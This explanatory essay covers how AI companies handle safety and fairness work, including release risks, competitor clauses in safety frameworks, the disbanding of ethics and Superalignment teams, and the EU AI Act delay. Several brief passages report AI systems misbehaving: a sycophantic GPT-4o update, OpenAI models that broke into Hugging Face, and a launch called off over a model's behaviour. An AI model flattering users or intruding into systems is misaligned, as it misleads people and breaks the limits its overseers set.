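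| A speech recogniser gets worse in one accent | Perhaps never, unless it compares accents | It can repair the model once it notices |
| A credit model wrongly refuses one group | Perhaps years later, after an audit | It can replace the model, but must review past refusals separately |
| A downloadable model helps criminals | Perhaps only after an attack | It can't recall the copies |

OpenAI has treated the last kind differently. Chief executive Sam Altman delayed a downloadable model for more safety work, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, and anyone who has them can keep running the model even if the company withdraws it, so the company has to do the important tests before release.

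Engineers can usually replace an unfair model, but the company may not know that it is unfair. A team that wants to ship with a known fairness problem should therefore compare groups from the first day and set a result that triggers a rollback. If it can't measure the groups after launch, it can't argue that it will correct the problem quickly.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A company may prefer to delay a release but worry that a competitor won't wait. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

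OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

One argument for such a clause is that a company's refusal to offer a dangerous ability may protect few people if criminals can already get it from a competitor's model. But a second unsafe product can still add to the harm, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

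The condition about staying more protective also allows standards to fall. If one company drops a safeguard, a second might loosen its own rules but stay slightly stricter than the first, and a third might do the same in response to the second. All of them can meet their own conditions while the industry becomes less safe. The public admission is probably the most useful condition, since it at least lets outsiders see the change and challenge the reasoning. It resembles a recorded exception at a release gate, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

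The Preparedness Framework still matters. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document about California and EU requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It calls the older framework the "foundation" for managing the most serious risks and says the older framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company can usually revise voluntary practices more easily than legal duties, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI expects to keep changing its approach.

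In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason concerned what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures. It was presumably worried that less careful competitors would carry on and gain ground.

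That worry is plausible, but a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company. If a company will pause only when its competitors do, outsiders can't rely on it to stop for a danger that it alone has noticed. However, a promise the company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, and openly withdrawing it is more honest than keeping it.

The two companies' written promises were a poor guide to what they did in August 2026. Despite its competition clause, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had rejected the need to slow its own work, citing the strength of its safeguards, Axios reported. This was one episode, and the companies may have faced different risks, since the models that had broken into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

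Both companies' reasons apply to a developer that holds back while others don't, and would be much weaker if every leading developer slowed down together. In September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development.

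## Keeping the work on the roadmap

When a company ships a product with a known fault, it often plans the repair for a later release. The repair then has to stay on the roadmap for several quarters, while managers change jobs and new features compete for the same engineers. Slow preventive work, such as building test data, has the same problem.

### How the work loses its place

A product manager can postpone a repair indefinitely without deciding against it. Suppose a team's main product metric is monthly users, its speech recogniser has a million of them, and repairing the errors in accent B would keep 300 (0.03%) from leaving this quarter. A new feature that takes the same 20 person-days would attract 5,000 people (0.5%), so the manager chooses the feature. Next quarter the manager compares the repair with another feature and makes the same choice.

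A trust and safety worker interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that quarterly goals "will get in the way" however much people want to do a good job. Someone had advised him early on to get the chief executive to make one of the North Star metrics about ethics or fairness, which he thought would have changed everything. With such a metric, the manager in the example would also have to reduce errors in accent B, and a new feature wouldn't meet that goal.

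Some product teams also assumed any fairness work would make their models less accurate or cost them revenue. The same worker often encountered this concern but said his suggestions had not made models worse in practice. If he is right, teams are dropping some repairs from the roadmap because they fear losses that nobody has measured.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that the difficulty of proving that a repair prevented harm also makes it harder for an ethics team to keep its funding. Proof is hardest to get when the harm is rare. Suppose a serious incident happens once every five years on average without responsibility work, and once every ten years with it. The chance of a year with no incident is about 82% without the work and 90% with it, so a year without an incident is almost no evidence of whether the work is useful. Even without the work, there is a 37% chance of going five years in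 a row with no incident.

Work on common harms is easier to justify, because a team can report how far an error rate has fallen. One staff advocate preferred to show managers a long-term downward trend instead of asking them to imagine how bad things might have been. But managers can demand numbers that nobody can supply. Another advocate's boss wanted research proposals on sustainability to state how much carbon the research would remove.

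Promotions depend on the same metrics as the quarterly goals, so an engineer who spends a quarter on a fairness repair may have little to show at the next performance review. Deng et al. describe several studies in which practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsibility work in favor of projects with more resources. People with the most choice of projects probably leave responsibility work first.

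Reorganisations do further damage. The intern who had three bosses in three months said he couldn't get the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating earlier projects. He thought managers were treating the company's structure like a product, making small changes to see whether a metric improved. Feature teams lose time too but keep their authority over the product, whereas ethics staff often depend on personal relationships to get anything done, and a reorganisation can end those in a day. A written agreement with a product team is more likely to survive, if the new manager agrees to honour it.

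### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft eliminated it as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

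Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the reorganisation. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, told staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting very high pressure on the company to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider. He declined because "the pressures remain the same", but he said that the team was evolving, that it would not go away, and that more of its work would move into the product teams. Five months later, the remaining members learned that they had lost their jobs.

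Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people working on its AI principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. This is a reasonable defence, since specialists inside product teams are closer to the people who fix problems. But the statement Platformer quoted included no figures, and those specialists work for managers under the same pressure to ship. One former employee said people would read the Office's principles without seeing how they applied, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them.

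In one of its last projects, the team warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles and damage Microsoft's brand, and it suggested blocking artists' names as prompts. Employees said the company launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company chose other changes. The commercial incentive was large, as Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

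### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This research needs a lot of computing power, so the pledge was a way to reserve capacity for it.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to the promised 20%. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The company's leaders also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%.

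The possible readings of such a promise differ a lot. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power a year when it makes the promise, and its capacity then doubles every year. Over four years, it has 1,500 units in total.

| What "20%" might mean | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original 100 units, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
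| 5% of the original 100 units, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% in the fourth | 2 | 20 | 1.3% |

On the last reading, a company could give the team very little for three years without breaking its promise. The team could not prove a breach until the fourth year, and Superalignment lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company.

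Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing budget. But one source said the shortages had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

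OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that safety work had to keep growing with the stakes of each new model. They described doing more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. That could justify moving resources from one kind of safety work to another, but it doesn't explain why the team, while it existed, had gone without the promised computing power.

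### Departures and cuts in 2026

OpenAI dissolved another small team in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. The Mission Alignment team had six people and lasted 16 months. Much like the team that Microsoft cut, it was supposed to turn safety principles into daily practice. Intelligibberish is a small site and a weaker source than the two above.

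Altman has explained why so many safety researchers have left OpenAI. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't suit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark suggests that a team's future can depend on whether its approach appeals to the company's leader.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems in September 2026, when it called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. But each closure breaks up working relationships and may leave projects without an owner. To find out whether a company has moved the work or dropped it, a reader can ask who now owns each of the old team's projects and how many hours they have for it.

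### Arguments that win support

Staff without authority over a product have to persuade the people who do have it. They mostly use five arguments.

Legal duty is the most effective argument for keeping fairness and safety work on the roadmap, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. Existing or expected laws had led some companies to set up teams to document their models or reduce unfairness in how they deliver advertisements. Deng and colleagues add that the argument works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. However, several participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that much of their team's effort had moved to legal requirements, leaving too little for explaining decisions to users or giving users more control.

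Product quality is a more welcome argument because it gives both teams the same aim. One ethics worker in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This argument works when a chatbot makes up facts, since nearly every user wants that fixed. It works less well when the change would benefit only a small group. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a product team resisted a plan to promote local civic content because such a "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect its main goals. Judging changes by product quality can even favour harmful ones. At one company, executives wanted to show less civic and political content of every kind to make the platform more entertaining, until another team pointed out that some of it was socially valuable.

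Customer demand can be persuasive because a sale may depend on it. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. But customers may ask only for what they themselves need. A bank might ask the supplier of a credit model for clearer explanations, but the applicants it wrongly rejects have no contract with the supplier and no easy way to request changes.

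Reputation is one of the main arguments practitioners use with senior leaders. They say responsible products keep customers' trust and avoid later costs. But a company can protect its reputation without reducing harm. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. The warning about Bing Image Creator also relied on the risk of brand damage, but employees said Microsoft didn't adopt the suggested protections.

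Ethics staff have the most power during a crisis, but only briefly. During elections, unrest or a public scandal, product teams accept changes they would normally resist. One participant said staff could be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". But people may already have been harmed by then, and tools built in a hurry are often hard to reuse. The best use of a crisis is probably to get a lasting rule adopted while managers are still paying attention, as OpenAI did when it changed its launch rules after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

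Deng and colleagues also describe a more practical approach, which is to reduce the time the work takes. If a better tool cut the accent repair from 20 person-days to five, the product manager would have to give up much less to fit it in.

### What staff advocates do, and what it costs them

For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI. Only eight had this work in their official job descriptions. Six volunteered for formal work such as training product teams, and the other eight raised problems as they came up in their ordinary jobs.

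The researchers identified 14 strategies for winning support and getting the work done. One advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, all marked red for the lowest level of progress, and then explained how many people and how much time it would take to reach the next level, which gave the executives a specific budget request instead of a general complaint. Another told product teams that decisions they had already made, such as keeping an AI feature away from confidential emails, were responsibility work. Teams that had seen this work as an extra burden could then see it as something they already did.

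Advocates also used company policy, but many tried other methods first. One compared policy to a hammer that is best used gently at the start. The advantage of policy over persuasion is that an advocate can point to a minimum standard without arguing for it every time.

These strategies may be useful to others, but the study doesn't show which of them work. Duran and colleagues collected the advocates' own accounts and didn't check whether products changed. Sixteen of the 22 advocates worked at one large company, as did two of the researchers. The other six described very similar problems, so the findings are less likely to reflect only that company's culture.

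The interviews are better evidence of how advocacy strains the people who do it. Advocates described doing extra work, asking for resources and repeatedly hearing "no". One said that leaders claimed to love responsible AI but didn't include it in the company's formal objectives, and that people got little recognition for it. Some doubted they could continue. One had begun to work mainly with colleagues who already cared. That is a sensible way to save energy, but it leaves the least interested teams with the least help. A company that relies on such people can lose much of its responsibility work when two or three of them get tired of it, even if it never cuts a team.

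### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". Like a minimum viable product, it includes only what the company needs for now. Ethics staff can get work done if it meets a legal requirement, improves the product for many users or ends a crisis. A product manager on one ethics team said that if a fairness problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

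The following examples are hypothetical, but they show which harms this approach would tend to miss:

| Harm | Legal risk | What a repair does to the product | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | High | Takes time, may improve its choices | Gets attention |
| A chatbot invents facts | Varies | Makes it more useful to nearly everyone | Gets attention |
| A speech recogniser fails in a small-market language | Usually low | Helps few users and delays features | Waits |
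| A video feed keeps adults watching longer than they want | Usually low | Reduces viewing time, the main product metric | Rarely gets attention before a crisis |

Minimum viable ethics is much better than nothing, because the first two harms are serious and many people face them. Its main fault is that the size of a harm has little influence on the result. The evidence comes from one set of interviews in 2023, so it can't show how common the pattern is now. It does fit wider research showing that responsibility work gets low priority.

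### Shared goals and protected capacity

The most direct remedy is to change what the product team has to achieve. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend putting joint goals into the official system product teams use to set their targets. For the speech recogniser, a joint goal might be to reduce the error rate in accent B from 8% to 6% by the end of March. A goal such as "hold two fairness workshops" would be easier to meet, but the team could meet it without changing the recogniser.

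A joint goal can still fail if missing it has no consequences. If a team has five goals and gets full credit for meeting four, it will probably miss the one that does least for the main product metric. The company could make the joint goal compulsory or count it in the product manager's performance review. No study described here compared teams that had joint goals with teams that didn't, so the case for them rests on interviews and on how strongly product teams respond to their other goals.

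Reserved capacity needs protection over many quarters, and the OpenAI pledge shows several ways a team can lose it. A firmer promise would specify an amount for each quarter and who may reduce it, and would require a public or company-wide report of what the team received. A commitment of two full-time engineers every quarter is easier to check than a percentage of a growing total.

An executive can protect this capacity, but only from people with less power. At Microsoft, the pressure came from the chief executive and the chief technology officer, so a vice-president could do little about it. At OpenAI, the team lost its protection when one person left. A company could reduce this risk by naming a second sponsor in advance and having a board committee approve any large cut. These steps wouldn't prevent every cut, but someone would have to propose a large one openly and give a reason.

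### Harm measures in routine experiments

When a fairness measure is built into the system engineers use to compare versions of a product, it appears in every experiment, even after the person who argued for it has left. This makes it harder to forget than a review that somebody has to request each time.

Engineers can still ignore the result. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often teams ship a change even though it crossed a measure's threshold. If 12 changes cross the threshold in a quarter and teams ship nine of them, the override rate is 75%. A manager who sees this figure every quarter can tell whether the measure affects decisions. A high rate might also mean that the threshold is badly chosen.

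Routine experiments have two other weaknesses. First, like small staged releases, they may include too few people from a small group. If each version goes to 20,000 users and 1% of them have accent B, one request from each gives only 200 cases per version, too few to catch most gaps of three percentage points. Second, small losses can add up. If ten releases each raise the error rate for accent B by 0.3 points, none crosses a one-point threshold, but together they raise it by three points. Teams can catch this by also comparing each release with a fixed older version, for example one from a year earlier.

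### Law as a lever

Legal requirements survive a change of manager better than other remedies do, because a new executive can't cancel them. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on the earlier interviews, argues that regulation could give leaders a reason to put ethics first and could protect the staff who work on it.

Companies often respond before a law takes effect. Deng and colleagues found many papers in which the prospect of regulation led companies to write policies, create roles and set aside money. A law that starts in 18 months can therefore help somebody defend a budget almost as much as one already in force, provided managers believe it will start on time.

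But companies can formally comply with a law without reducing harm. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and compare it with the history of American anti-discrimination law. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman showed that employers responded to vague rules by creating personnel procedures, and that courts came to accept those procedures as evidence of compliance even where little had changed. A vague duty to "manage bias" could have the same effect on AI companies. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend more specific standards for accuracy and fairness in sensitive fields, with real penalties. Deng and colleagues want companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found.

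### When the legal deadline moves

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

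None of the studies here measured how the delay affected companies internally, but the way roadmaps work suggests some likely effects. A product manager who had reserved engineers for August 2026 now had a good reason to move them back to features. Work justified only by the legal requirement would have been the easiest to postpone. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money that slower competitors could keep for another year, so they may be less willing to prepare early for the next deadline. Because the date has moved once, managers may also expect it to move again.

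The delay also helps teams that had no chance of meeting the old deadline. They now have time to collect proper test data and fix the problems they find, when they might otherwise have produced a lot of documents and left the product unchanged. Existing anti-discrimination and privacy laws still apply in the meantime, so the team behind a hiring tool has a legal reason to continue this work.

A company can make its roadmap less sensitive to such changes by separating the work that depends on the law's details from the work it needs anyway. It can wait to fill in an official form until the requirements are settled. Under almost any version of the rules, it will need test data, comparisons between groups and repairs, and it can set internal deadlines for them.

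The new deadline also leaves teams less time than it seems to. Suppose a team needs five months to build test data, one six-week cycle to test, two cycles to fix the problems it finds and one to retest. That is about ten and a half months, so the team would have to start by mid-January 2027 to finish by 2 December 2027. If its product manager leaves the work out of the plan for the first quarter of 2027, the team will probably miss the deadline or have to skip the retest.
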